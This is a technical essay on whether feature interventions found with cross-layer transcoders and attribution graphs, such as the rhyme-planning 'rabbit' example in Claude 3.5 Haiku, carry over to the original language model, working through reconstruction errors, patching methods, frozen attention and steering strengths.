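# Do planning interventions found with cross-layer transcoders hold in the original language model?

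## The replacement model, the original model and the rhyming example

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. In one of its methods, circuit tracing, researchers study a language model through a stand-in, a second network trained to imitate parts of the model using units that people can interpret. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set out the method in *Circuit Tracing*. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. In their best-known example, Haiku appears to choose a rhyming word before it starts the line that will end in it. The main evidence is that changing the units that represent the word produces a different line. However, those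 units are part of the stand-in, and the claim is about Haiku itself.

### Inside the language model

A language model takes text split into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation, line breaks) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. The scores are converted into probabilities, a sampling rule picks one token, and the model runs again on the text with that token added. This loop does not require the model to prepare for later tokens.

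For each token position the model holds a vector, a long list of numbers, which successive layers modify. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Every layer adds two things to it, the output of an attention block and the output of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out normalisation:

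$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The stream at any depth is therefore the token's initial embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can edit it by adding a vector at some layer, and the later layers will process that vector along with the rest.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a pattern, a table of weights that determines how much each position takes from each earlier one, and a separate linear map determines what information is moved. The MLP works on one position at a time. It maps the vector linearly to a much larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron and maps the result linearly back to the original size. Models also repeatedly rescale the stream, dividing it by a normalisation denominator,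 a number that depends on the current vector.

Most of the model's neurons are hard to label simply, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share them. Barez and colleagues caution that this is still a hypothesis for large models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every concept. Whatever the cause, turning down one neuron tends to affect several concepts at once, which makes it a poor way to test the role of any one of them.

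### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder imitates an MLP with a larger number of units, of which only a few are active at any moment. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Theirs were per-layer transcoders: each one takes the input $h$ of a single MLP and predicts that same MLP's output. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use this kind too and define it by

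$$z = f(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Here $f$ is an activation function that leaves most entries of $z$ at zero. Each entry is the activation of one feature. The feature's row in $W_{enc}$ determines what it responds to, and its column in $W_{dec}$ is its decoder direction, the vector it adds to the output when active. People label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and at the tokens that its decoder direction promotes.

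In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature still reads the residual stream at one layer, but it writes to the MLP output of that layer and of every layer after it. Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ the true MLP output there. Ameisen and colleagues compute the feature activations and the reconstruction as

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{k\to\ell}\,a^{k}$$

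JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. The reconstruction at layer 10 adds up contributions from features that read at layers 1 to 10. Each feature has a separate decoder direction for each layer it writes to.

Training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2, \qquad L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^\ell\right)$$

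The reconstruction loss penalises any gap between the imitation and the true MLP output. The sparsity loss penalises active features. Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature adds little more to this loss than a moderately active one, so the total is roughly proportional to the number of active features. Each activation is multiplied by the length of the feature's decoder vectors because training could otherwise lower the loss by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoders to match. The constants $\lambda$ and $c$ set the strength and the sharpness of the penalty. In the largest CLT for Haiku, with 30 million features, about 235 were active on an average token.

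Neither loss directly rewards the CLT for computing its output the way the original model does. The CLT does have to match the MLP output at every layer, which is the closest thing to such a reward and is harder than imitating only the final answer. Ameisen and colleagues hope this requirement leaves less room for the CLT to diverge from the original model, but they say it is not a guarantee.

Writing across layers is useful mostly because it makes the resulting explanations shorter. When a concept persists through many layers, per-layer transcoders need a new feature for it at each one. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders produced a path of length seven consisting entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. However, CLTs require more computation. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple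 Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a CLT for the 12-layer model GPT-2 Small with 49,152 features per layer. It needs 78 decoder matrices, one for each pair of reading and writing layers, whereas per-layer transcoders would need 12. CLTs can also be less faithful to the original model. In the per-layer version of the Copenhagen example, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforce each other through the layers. If the original model also does this, the CLT explanation omits it.

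### Three models that are easy to confuse

The original model is the unmodified language model, whose planning is in dispute. A trained CLT yields two more models, which differ in what they replace and what they hold fixed.

| | Original model | Full replacement model | Local replacement model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs | true outputs | CLT reconstruction | CLT reconstruction plus a stored error |
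| Attention patterns | recomputed on every run | recomputed on every run | frozen at the original model's values |
| Normalisation denominators | recomputed on every run | recomputed on every run | frozen at the original model's values |
| Valid for | any prompt | any prompt | one prompt |
| Output before any edit | (reference) | may differ from the original | identical to the original |

In the full replacement model, the CLT's reconstruction replaces the MLP output at every layer, with no correction, and attention runs as usual on the resulting vectors. The CLT was trained only on activations from the original model. When it runs in place of the MLPs, its mistakes in early layers change the residual stream that its later features read, so errors can compound. Researchers use this model mainly to check how good a transcoder is.

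For tracing a particular answer they build the local replacement model. On a fixed prompt they run the original model once and record its attention patterns, its normalisation denominators and, at each layer and token position, the reconstruction error

$$e^\ell = y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$$

They then freeze the patterns and denominators and add each error back as a constant. Since $\hat{y}^\ell + e^\ell = y^\ell$, every activation and logit exactly matches the original model's. This match follows from arithmetic, so a badly trained transcoder would achieve it too, with larger error terms.

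Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate further away. Editing a feature moves the model away from that point. The edit changes the reconstruction $\hat{y}^\ell$ but leaves the stored errors and frozen patterns fixed, although the computations behind them might also have changed in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for the extent to which the two models still respond alike to such perturbations.

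### Attribution graphs and error nodes

An attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model's computation on one prompt, traced back from an output token. Its nodes are the active features at their token positions, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the output logits and the error nodes. An edge from a source $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

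where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the linear routes from the source's decoder directions to the target's encoder, through the residual stream and the frozen attention. With the other nonlinearities held constant, the edges into a feature sum exactly to its input before the threshold. An error node stands for the reconstruction error at one layer and token. It has edges going out and none coming in, so error nodes, as Ameisen and colleagues put it, "pop out of nowhere". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for saying "rabbit" received 3 units from a feature on an earlier token, 1 from a rhyme feature and 2 from an error node. A third of its input would then have no traceable cause.

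Even short prompts can yield graphs with millions of edges. Researchers prune them, typically cutting the number of nodes tenfold while losing about a fifth of the behaviour explained, and then group similar features by hand into supernodes. Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the attention heads moved it. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They treat each graph as a hypothesis about the original model and test it by intervening in that model.

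### The carrot and the rabbit

Papers in this literature use the same couplet as a running example. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the words "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and took the most likely token at each step. Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The last word has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after "starving", and a model could meet both requirements in two obvious ways.

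Under the improvisation hypothesis, the model writes the second line token by token without planning its ending, and chooses a rhyming word only when one is due. It then chooses "rabbit" because the word fits both the rhyme and the meaning. Under the planning hypothesis, the model represents "rabbit" before it writes the second line, most plausibly at the line break, and composes the line to end with that word. Lindsey and colleagues expected improvisation but found evidence of planning in the graph.

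Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if it does both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word some tokens later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to produce a context that the word fits. Their example of forward planning without backward planning is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A representation of Austin may well be present at "Texas" and cause the model to write "Austin" later, but the model hardly needs it to write "is". *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as stages of a single process, in which the model first represents the goal and then conditions the intermediate words on it.

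Both definitions require causal evidence, so it is not enough to show that a future word can be predicted from the model's internal state. Researchers can often train a small classifier, called a probe, to make such predictions. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many tokens ahead, but nobody would say that the model plans. Tests for planning therefore rely on edits to the internal state.

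*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) uses this same couplet to test whether a model plans or improvises. If the model plans, suppressing the features for the future word at an early position should change the next token, change at least one of the words in between, and remove the future word from the line. If it improvises, the same suppression should have an effect only at the position just before the future word. These aren't the only possibilities, since a model could choose the sound of the rhyme early and the word late.

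Suppose a graph has "rabbit" features at the line break, and a researcher turns them down and turns up a feature for "green". In the local replacement model, the graph's weights and the features' thresholds determine the effects. To make the corresponding edit in the original model, the researcher computes how much the feature outputs have changed, which for a per-layer transcoder is $\Delta = W_{dec}(z' - z)$ with $z'$ the edited activations, and adds $\Delta$ to the true MLP output. The edit may not have the predicted effect there, because the rest of the original model can respond to it, and other pathways, including whatever the error nodes stood in for, may outweigh the change. A failure would not show that the model improvises, since the transcoder may have no good feature for the word the model had planned.

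Even if the line changes as predicted, the original model may not use the same mechanism. A strong enough push towards "green" might produce "green" in a model that never used that direction to plan anything. A transcoder can also get the right outputs in fewer steps than the original model. The LessWrong post *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example in which a one-layer CLT perfectly reconstructs a circuit that really has two steps. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the multi-step paths in their own graphs may not exist in the underlying model, even when intervening on the features gives the expected output.

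## What theory says about when an edit should transfer

The local replacement model stores errors computed on the unedited prompt. After an edit, how well it agrees with the original model depends on whether those errors are still roughly right.

### The size of the error and the change in the error

Take a single MLP with the true function $y$ and a transcoder $r$ that imitates it. The reconstruction error at an input $x$ is $e(x) = y(x) - r(x)$. On a prompt where the input is $x_0$, the local replacement model computes

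$$\tilde{y}(x) = r(x) + e(x_0)$$

At $x_0$ this equals $y(x_0)$. Now suppose that an edit moves the input by $d$. The original model gives $y(x_0+d) = r(x_0+d) + e(x_0+d)$, and the local replacement model gives $r(x_0+d) + e(x_0)$. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$y(x_0+d) - \tilde{y}(x_0+d) = e(x_0+d) - e(x_0)$$

The transcoder's output cancels, leaving only the change in the error. The effect therefore transfers exactly through this MLP if the edit doesn't change the error, however large the error is, but it transfers badly if the edit changes the error a lot, even from close to zero.

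Two invented cases, which use single numbers instead of vectors, show how much size and change can differ. In both, the true function is $y = 3x$, the prompt sets $x_0 = 1$, and the edit moves $x$ to 0, which lowers the true output from 3 to 0.

| | $r(x) = 1.9 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | $r(x) = 3x - 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction at $x = 1$ | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Stored error | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Reconstruction at $x = 0$ | 1.9 | −1.5 |
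| Local replacement output at $x = 0$ | 2.0 | 0 |
| Predicted change | −1 | −3 |
| True change | −3 | −3 |

The transcoder $1.9 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ reproduces 97% of the output on this prompt but predicts only a third of the edit's effect. Most of its output is a constant, and the total happens to be about right at $x = 1$. The transcoder $3x - 1.5$ misses half of the output but has the correct slope, so it predicts the edit's effect exactly. The second transcoder would look much worse in an attribution graph, because an error node would supply half of the output. A large error node may contain a second mechanism, but it doesn't by itself mean that edits will fail to transfer.

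Low error still counts for something. The change in the error can't be larger than the two errors put together:

$$|e(x_0+d) - e(x_0)| \le |e(x_0+d)| + |e(x_0)|$$

A transcoder that is accurate both where the edit starts and where it ends will therefore predict the effect well. The first transcoder in the table fails because its error at $x = 0$ is −1.9. So a low average error on ordinary text is evidence that an edit will transfer if it leaves the model in a state that ordinary text could have produced, but much weaker evidence for other edits. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a CLT with zero error on its whole training distribution might still have learned a different function, with large errors elsewhere. Real CLTs don't reach zero error, and the normalised error was about 11.5% for their largest CLT on an 18-layer research model and 21.7% for the largest one on Haiku.

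The full replacement model has no stored errors, so it tests whether those errors are large enough to matter on unedited text. Barez and colleagues note that when CLT reconstructions replace all the MLP outputs, the most likely next token matches the original model's on only about half of prompts from the Pile, a large text collection. A transcoder could do badly on this test and still predict the effects of edits well, as $3x - 1.5$ does.

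*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a more general objection to output matching. Output matching is a behavioural criterion, so two mechanisms that always give the same output in the tests count as equally faithful, even if the readable parts of the transcoder correspond to nothing in the original model. Edits improve on this because they test states that unedited prompts may never produce, and because researchers measure the result in the original model's output. They don't remove the problem completely, since two mechanisms could also respond alike to every edit anyone has tried.

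### Small edits and wrong slopes

For a small edit, the change in the error is approximately linear in $d$:

$$e(x_0+d) - e(x_0) \approx \left(J_y(x_0) - J_r(x_0)\right) d$$

$J$ is the Jacobian, the table of slopes that gives the change in each output per unit change in each input. In the scalar cases, the true slope is 3, and the transcoders' slopes at $x_0$ are 1 and 3. So for small edits, transfer requires the transcoder to match the MLP's slopes, whereas the reconstruction loss trains it to match the MLP's values.

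Ordinary training can produce a transcoder that matches the original network's outputs but has the wrong slopes. In an informal, preliminary note, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders to imitate a network that takes the absolute value of each number in its input. With varied data, the transcoder learned the right mechanism. Olah then made one input, with 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else, account for 5% of the data. The transcoder developed a feature that detected this input as a whole and produced the whole output. Nothing in the original network does this, but the sparsity loss favours it because one active feature can replace three.

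Suppose, with invented weights, that the memorising feature has activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and writes it to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated input it gives 1, 1, 1, which is correct. Setting $x_1$ to 0 changes the true outputs to 0, 1, 1, but the feature's activation falls to 0, so it contributes nothing to any of the three. A researcher who trusted the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the second and third outputs depended on the first input. Something similar might happen with a couplet that occurs many times in a transcoder's training data. But the original model might have memorised the couplet too, in which case a memorising feature would be accurate.

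Olah's proposed remedy is to add the mismatch in slopes to the training loss:

$$\lVert J_{MLP} - J_{Transcoder} \rVert_F^2$$

Computing this in full would take a great deal of computation, but training can estimate it by comparing how the two networks respond to random directions. In the toy problem, the extra loss removed the memorising feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah doesn't think a perfect match is desirable in real models, because of superposition. If a concept is spread over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, the true Jacobian contains one strong direction for the active concept and nine weak ones for the rest. A readable transcoder should probably leave out the weak ones, even though it will then slightly mispredict the effects of edits along those directions.

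### How disagreement passes from layer to layer

An edit to a planned word has to pass through many layers before it affects the output. After the edited layer, the two models generally no longer have the same inputs. Let $x_o$ be the input to a later MLP in the edited original model and $x_l$ the input at the same place in the edited local replacement model. The gap between the outputs there is

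$$y(x_o) - r(x_l) - e(x_0) = \left[y(x_o) - y(x_l)\right] + \left[e(x_l) - e(x_0)\right]$$

The first bracket is the disagreement inherited from earlier layers, after the true MLP has acted on it. The second is new disagreement from this layer's outdated error. The inherited part can shrink or grow, and the new part can cancel some of it, so the algebra doesn't imply that the gap increases with depth, though in measurements it does increase considerably.

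Cross-layer features complicate transfer because a CLT's reconstruction at layer 7 depends on what its features read at layers 1 to 7, whereas the true MLP at layer 7 reads only the residual stream at layer 7. In the earlier example, a CLT collapsed a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features into features at layer 1. If the original model really does pass "Copenhagen" from layer to layer, the later links in its chain lose their input when someone removes "Copenhagen" from the residual stream at layer 4. The CLT's layer-1 features read the stream before the edit, so they still write "Copenhagen" into layers 5, 6 and 7. The error at those layers must therefore change, even if the CLT reconstructed them perfectly before the edit.

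### Putting an edit into the original model

With a per-layer transcoder, making the edit in the original model is simple. Hanna and Ameisen edit the feature activations from $a$ to $a'$, then add the resulting change in the features' output, $W_{dec}(a' - a)$, to the MLP output during the forward pass.

With a CLT the same recipe can count one effect several times. Consider a layer-1 feature that writes 1 unit to the MLP outputs at layers 2 and 3. Suppose that in the original model layer 3 produces its unit by copying layer 2's. Turning the feature off should lower both outputs from 1 to 0. If the researcher subtracts 1 at each layer during the run, layer 2 falls to 0 as intended. Layer 3 then copies that 0, and the researcher subtracts another 1, which leaves −1. The error grows if the pattern continues to a layer 4 that copies layer 3:

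| MLP output | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Intended result | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtracting 1 at each layer during the run | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Constrained patching over layers 2 to 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Constrained patching, the method that Ameisen and colleagues use for most of their experiments, avoids double counting by preventing the layers in a chosen range from reacting to one another:

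1. Run the original model on the unedited prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a range of layers. At each layer $\ell$ in the range, add the change in the feature's contribution, $W_{dec}^{k\to\ell}(a' - a)$, to the recorded MLP output, where $k$ is the layer at which the feature reads.
3. Run the model again with the MLP outputs in the range clamped, or held fixed, at these sums. The MLPs after the range compute their outputs as usual.

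Layer 3 can no longer copy the edited layer 2, so the feature's effect enters each layer once. But the clamp would produce the same zeros if layer 3 had never copied layer 2. Inside the range, the method forces the original model to match the CLT's description of the feature, so only the layers after the range can provide evidence against that description.

The clamp also removes real effects of an edit. Suppose a researcher edits a layer-1 feature over layers 1 to 5, and this changes the activation of a feature at layer 3. In the original model, that change might alter the MLP outputs at layers 4 and 5, but the clamp fixes those outputs in advance, so some or all of the effect is lost. Stopping the range earlier leaves more layers free to respond but omits more of what the feature writes. Extending the range to the last layer includes everything the feature writes, but then no MLP can respond,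 so the experiment doesn't test how the model reacts.

For example, Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". According to the graph, features for "Analytics" act mainly through features for saying particular letters, at layer 13 and later. The effect of suppressing an "Analytics" feature should therefore level off before the range reaches layer 13, then weaken as the range extends over the layers through which the feature acts. In their case studies, they typically tried several ranges and reported the one with the largest effect. This is a reasonable way to test whether a feature can influence the output at all, but the size of an effect selected this way is hard to compare with a prediction.

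Iterative patching keeps the knock-on effects of an edit. After editing a feature, the researcher recomputes the features that read at the next layer, decodes them, and repeats this to the end of the range. The resulting residual stream then goes back into the original model, which computes the rest. Errors can cascade through the repeated encoding and decoding. More importantly for transfer, the replacement model, not the original, computes the knock-on effects inside the range. If the CLT includes an intermediate step that the original model lacks, iterative patching will still carry out that step.

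Both methods are in common use. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for building attribution graphs (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025), uses iterative patching by default and offers constrained patching as an option. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues used constrained patching on Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, with a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones over layers 16 to 21, a range they chose to be late enough for every edited feature to have an effect. The top answer changed from "Austin" (44%) to "Sacramento" (30%). The same change in feature activations would have been a different intervention on the model with another patching method or layer range, so an edit may fail to replicate because of the patching rather than the mechanism.

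### Effects that the method guarantees

Many intervention diagrams show how an edit to one feature changes the activation of another. Some of these changes would occur whatever the original model was doing. Suppose that feature A writes to the stream and feature B reads it at a later layer. With attention frozen and the MLP outputs clamped up to the layer where B reads, nothing between them can respond except through fixed linear maps. Editing A changes B's input by

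$$(a'_A - a_A)\,w_{A\to B}$$

and $w_{A\to B}$ is the same weight that researchers used to draw the edge from A to B. If a "rabbit" feature receives 3 of its 6 units of input from A, turning A off lowers its input to 3. The experiment has done the graph's arithmetic a second time. B isn't a part of the original model either, since its activation is just the transcoder's encoder applied to the original model's stream.

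Ameisen and colleagues say that such direct effects are "nearly forced to be confirmed" when attention is frozen, and certain to be confirmed when the range ends at the target feature's own layer. If the graph runs from A to B to C to a token X, turning A down lowers B "for free", as they put it, so their experiments test whether C and X then change as well.

In the graph for the carrot couplet, features for the rhyming sound activate "rabbit" features at the line break. These activate features for saying "rabbit" just before the last word, which raise the probability of that word. Suppressing the rhyme features will lower the "rabbit" features almost automatically if the connection is direct. A resulting fall in the probability of "rabbit" at the end of the line is more informative.

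The original model can depart from the graph only after the clamped range, either because other pathways outweigh the edit or because the graph's later steps don't exist in the model. Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's output the most important validation, because they are easy to interpret and don't depend on the transcoder's readings.

An edit's effect on the output can also be partly predetermined by the choice of feature. The decoder direction of a feature for saying "rabbit" may directly raise the score of "rabbit", and researchers often choose the label for that reason. Boosting the feature then makes the word more likely without any contribution from later MLPs. Hanna and Ameisen controlled for this in their study of Qwen-3 models choosing "an" before "accountant". They repeated the edits to the "accountant" features with the model's other features frozen, which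 leaves only the direct effect. The results were much weaker than when the other features could change, so the choice of "an" depended substantially on later steps.

Those later steps are also where a CLT is most likely to be wrong, because CLTs tend to shorten circuits, as *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates in a toy model. Suppose A causes B, B causes C, and C alone causes X, but the CLT attributes a third of X's input to each of A, B and C. Both versions produce the same X on the original prompt. Blocking B should remove a third of X's input according to the CLT, but all of it in the original chain. A researcher who checks only whether X fell would count this as a success for the CLT. Telling the two versions apart requires comparing the size of the drop or checking whether C fell too.

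### Attention patterns, frozen or free

In their perturbation experiments, Ameisen and colleagues hold the original model's attention patterns at their values from the unedited run. The later MLPs respond to the edit, but each attention head still takes information from the same positions in the same proportions. This is a fair comparison with the local replacement model, whose patterns are also frozen. However, the results describe a partly frozen original model, and in ordinary use the patterns could change.

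How much they would change depends on the prompt. A head scores each earlier position by combining the stream at the current position, $q$, with the stream at the earlier one, $k$. Leaving out details such as positional encoding, the score has the form

$$s = q^\top W_{QK}\,k$$

and an edit that adds $d$ to the earlier position changes the score by $q^\top W_{QK}\,d$. The head then converts its scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose that it scores the line break at 2 and one other position at 0. It takes 88% of its information from the line break. If an edit to the planned word also lowers the line break's score to 0, this falls to 50%. A frozen head would still take 88%, so the frozen experiment would miss a large part of what the edit does.

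Sometimes such shifts in attention are the main mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues found that in Haiku's circuit for opposites, features for "antonym" seem to turn "small" into "large" by changing where heads attend. Their graphs can't show such changes. Rhyming may partly work this way too. In Qwen-3, Hanna and Ameisen found features near the end of a line of verse that make the model attend back to the end of the previous line, where it picks up the rhyming sound.

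Attention patterns that are free to change can also undo an edit. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied how Haiku repeats the name "Sally" after a second mention of "Aunt". When they weakened the features that let certain heads find the name, Haiku predicted generic aunts' names instead. They had to edit roughly 3 to 10% of the heads to get this result, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads. They hypothesize that when one head stops attending to the name, a head in a later layer starts to do so. An effect found with frozen attention might therefore be weaker or absent when attention patterns can change to compensate.

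Planning experiments come in two forms, which differ in how much can be frozen. In one, the researcher keeps the original second line up to its last word, edits the features at the line break, and measures the probability of each possible ending. All the tokens are already there, so the researcher can freeze every attention pattern. In the other, the model writes a new line after the edit. The new tokens have no recorded attention patterns or MLP outputs, so the model has to compute these afresh, and each word it writes affects the next. Lindsey and colleagues did this with poems, resampling the whole final line. Similarly, Hanna and colleagues suppressed Gemma-2 2B's Spanish features throughout a sentence about Michael Jordan, including while the model wrote the continuation, which was in English.

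Only the free-running form can show that a plan shapes the words leading up to the rhyme. It is also the furthest from the local replacement model, which covers one fixed prompt and makes no numerical prediction for a line of new text. Researchers instead test a looser prediction, such as that the line will end in "green" and make sense. A success is good evidence that the edited direction can steer the original model's writing, but weaker evidence for the specific connections in the graph.

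### Strengths beyond the natural range

Setting a feature to zero is the most natural way to test it, but often isn't enough to change the model's prediction. Ameisen and colleagues frequently had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, and when they inserted a new feature they often used activations well above its usual ones. Hanna and Ameisen searched by hand for strengths that worked on Qwen-3's rhymes, and settled on −3 for the old rhyme and 7 for the new one. In the Texas experiment on Gemma, the strengths were −4 and 10.

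Ameisen and colleagues suspect that an edit can have a weak effect even when the features play the role shown in the graph, because the edit captures only part of the mechanism. A constrained edit leaves out whatever the feature writes to layers after the edited range. The edited group may also include only a few of the many features among which the transcoder has split the concept. In the acronym example, the group for saying "A" contained a single feature and worked through an intermediate group, whereas the group for saying "D" contained six features. Suppressing the "A" group had only a minor effect at −1 but a visible one at −5. Components that were inactive before the edit might also switch on and dampen its effect, as the attention heads in the "Sally" example seem to do.

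Suppose the original model has 3 units of support for "rabbit" and the edited feature accounts for 1 of them. Setting the feature to zero leaves 2 units, which may be enough for the model to write "rabbit" anyway. Setting it to −2 times its value cancels those 2 units as well, leaving no support. On this reading, the unnaturally strong edit makes up for the transcoder's incomplete coverage, and the conclusion about "rabbit" is sound.

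The same success could occur without any such mechanism. Suppose "rabbit" has a score of 10 and "green" a score of 2, and a "green" feature at its usual strength adds 1 to the score of "green". At ten times that strength it adds 10, and "green" wins by 12 to 10. The experiment shows that the direction promotes "green", which may already have been obvious from its decoder, but not that the model ever uses the feature at its usual strength to choose a rhyme. The delay in planning experiments is some evidence against this explanation, because a crude push at the line break might be expected to produce "green" immediately rather than six words later in a suitable sentence. But later positions can still attend back to the line break and pick up the push there, so the delay doesn't rule the explanation out.

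Large strengths also take the edit outside the region where the transcoder is reliable. The error can change more as $d$ grows, and some edits create states that the transcoder can't produce on any input. ReLU and JumpReLU features are never negative, so setting a feature to −3 pushes in the opposite direction rather than just removing the concept, and the transcoder's training did not determine what effect that should have.

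Normalisation widens the gap between the local replacement model and the original, because the replacement model keeps dividing by the stream's length from before the edit. If a stream has two components, 3 and 4, its length is 5, and normalising gives 0.6 and 0.8. If an edit multiplies the first component by ten, the length becomes about 30.3, and the original model's next layer receives 0.99 and 0.13. The local replacement model still divides by 5, so its next layer receives 6 and 0.8. This overstates the edited component sixfold and leaves the other at 0.8, when in the original model it falls to 0.13. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that missing normalisation is why the two models can differ so much in the size of an effect even when its direction is similar.

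For these reasons, an effect at zero, or at a strength the feature reaches on ordinary text, is better evidence than the same effect at −4 or 10. It also helps to report results across the whole range of strengths. As long as no feature crosses its threshold, effects in the local replacement model are proportional to the edit, so the graph can be used to predict the effect at every strength, not only at the one that changes the word. Lindsey and colleagues report some results of this kind for an edit that made Haiku produce synonyms instead of opposites. They applied the synonym features at six times their normal activation, which they call unnatural, but the answer had already switched at about four times in English, French and Chinese. This agreement suggests that the edit acts on something the languages share. At their normal activation, the synonym features did not change the answer in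 any of the three languages.

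## Measured agreement between the two models under perturbation

How much the stored errors change under an edit depends on the model and transcoder, so it has to be measured in each case. Ameisen and colleagues measured it for their 18-layer research model. They also reported several quantities that involve no edit, which readers can easily mistake for evidence about whether interventions transfer to the original model.

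### Output agreement without error correction

The simplest measure of agreement is how often the full replacement model, which has no stored errors, gives the same most likely next token as the original. With the 18-layer model's largest CLT, which has 10 million features, the two matched on about 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues sampled short sequences at random from the Pile, excluding books, and kept only cases where the original model predicted the true next token with less than 80% confidence, to filter out "boring" tokens.

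This filter makes the 50% agreement hard to compare with figures from other papers. When the original model is nearly certain of the next token, a replacement model can make large errors and still pick the same token, so agreement would probably be higher on unfiltered text.

No edits were made in this comparison, so neither a match nor a mismatch settles whether edits will transfer. But on about half of these prompts, the features alone give a different answer from the original model. The local replacement model reaches the original's answer on those prompts only with the help of the stored errors, which are constants with no known cause.

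### How much of a graph comes from errors

The same CLT has a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token. Haiku's largest CLT has an error of 21.7%. Both errors are averages over layers. If they are squared errors, as in the training loss, an error of 21.7% corresponds to an error vector about 47% as long as the true MLP output, because $\sqrt{0.217} \approx 0.47$.

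Ameisen and colleagues also calculate how much of an attribution graph rests on error nodes. They take the absolute value of every edge weight and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, $A^2$ contains the strengths of all two-step paths, $A^3$ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on each other node is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

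The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's direct input that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, averaged over the graph with more weight on nodes that influence the output more.

For a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the CLT's graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A graph built from per-layer transcoders, also with 10 million features in total, scored 0.78 and 0.37. The CLT is barely ahead on completeness and far ahead on replacement, and a simple calculation suggests that path length explains most of the difference. If errors supply 20% of every node's input, completeness is 0.8 however long the paths are. The replacement score, however, loses a fifth at every step, which leaves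 0.64 after two steps and 0.41 after four. On another prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps long with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Combining these lengths with the completeness scores gives

$$0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60, \qquad 0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$$

which is close to the reported 0.61 and 0.37. So the CLT seems to explain each step about as well as per-layer transcoders do, but to use fewer steps. This is an improvement if the original model also uses few steps. If the CLT has collapsed a chain that the original model really goes through, its replacement score goes up while its account of the mechanism gets worse.

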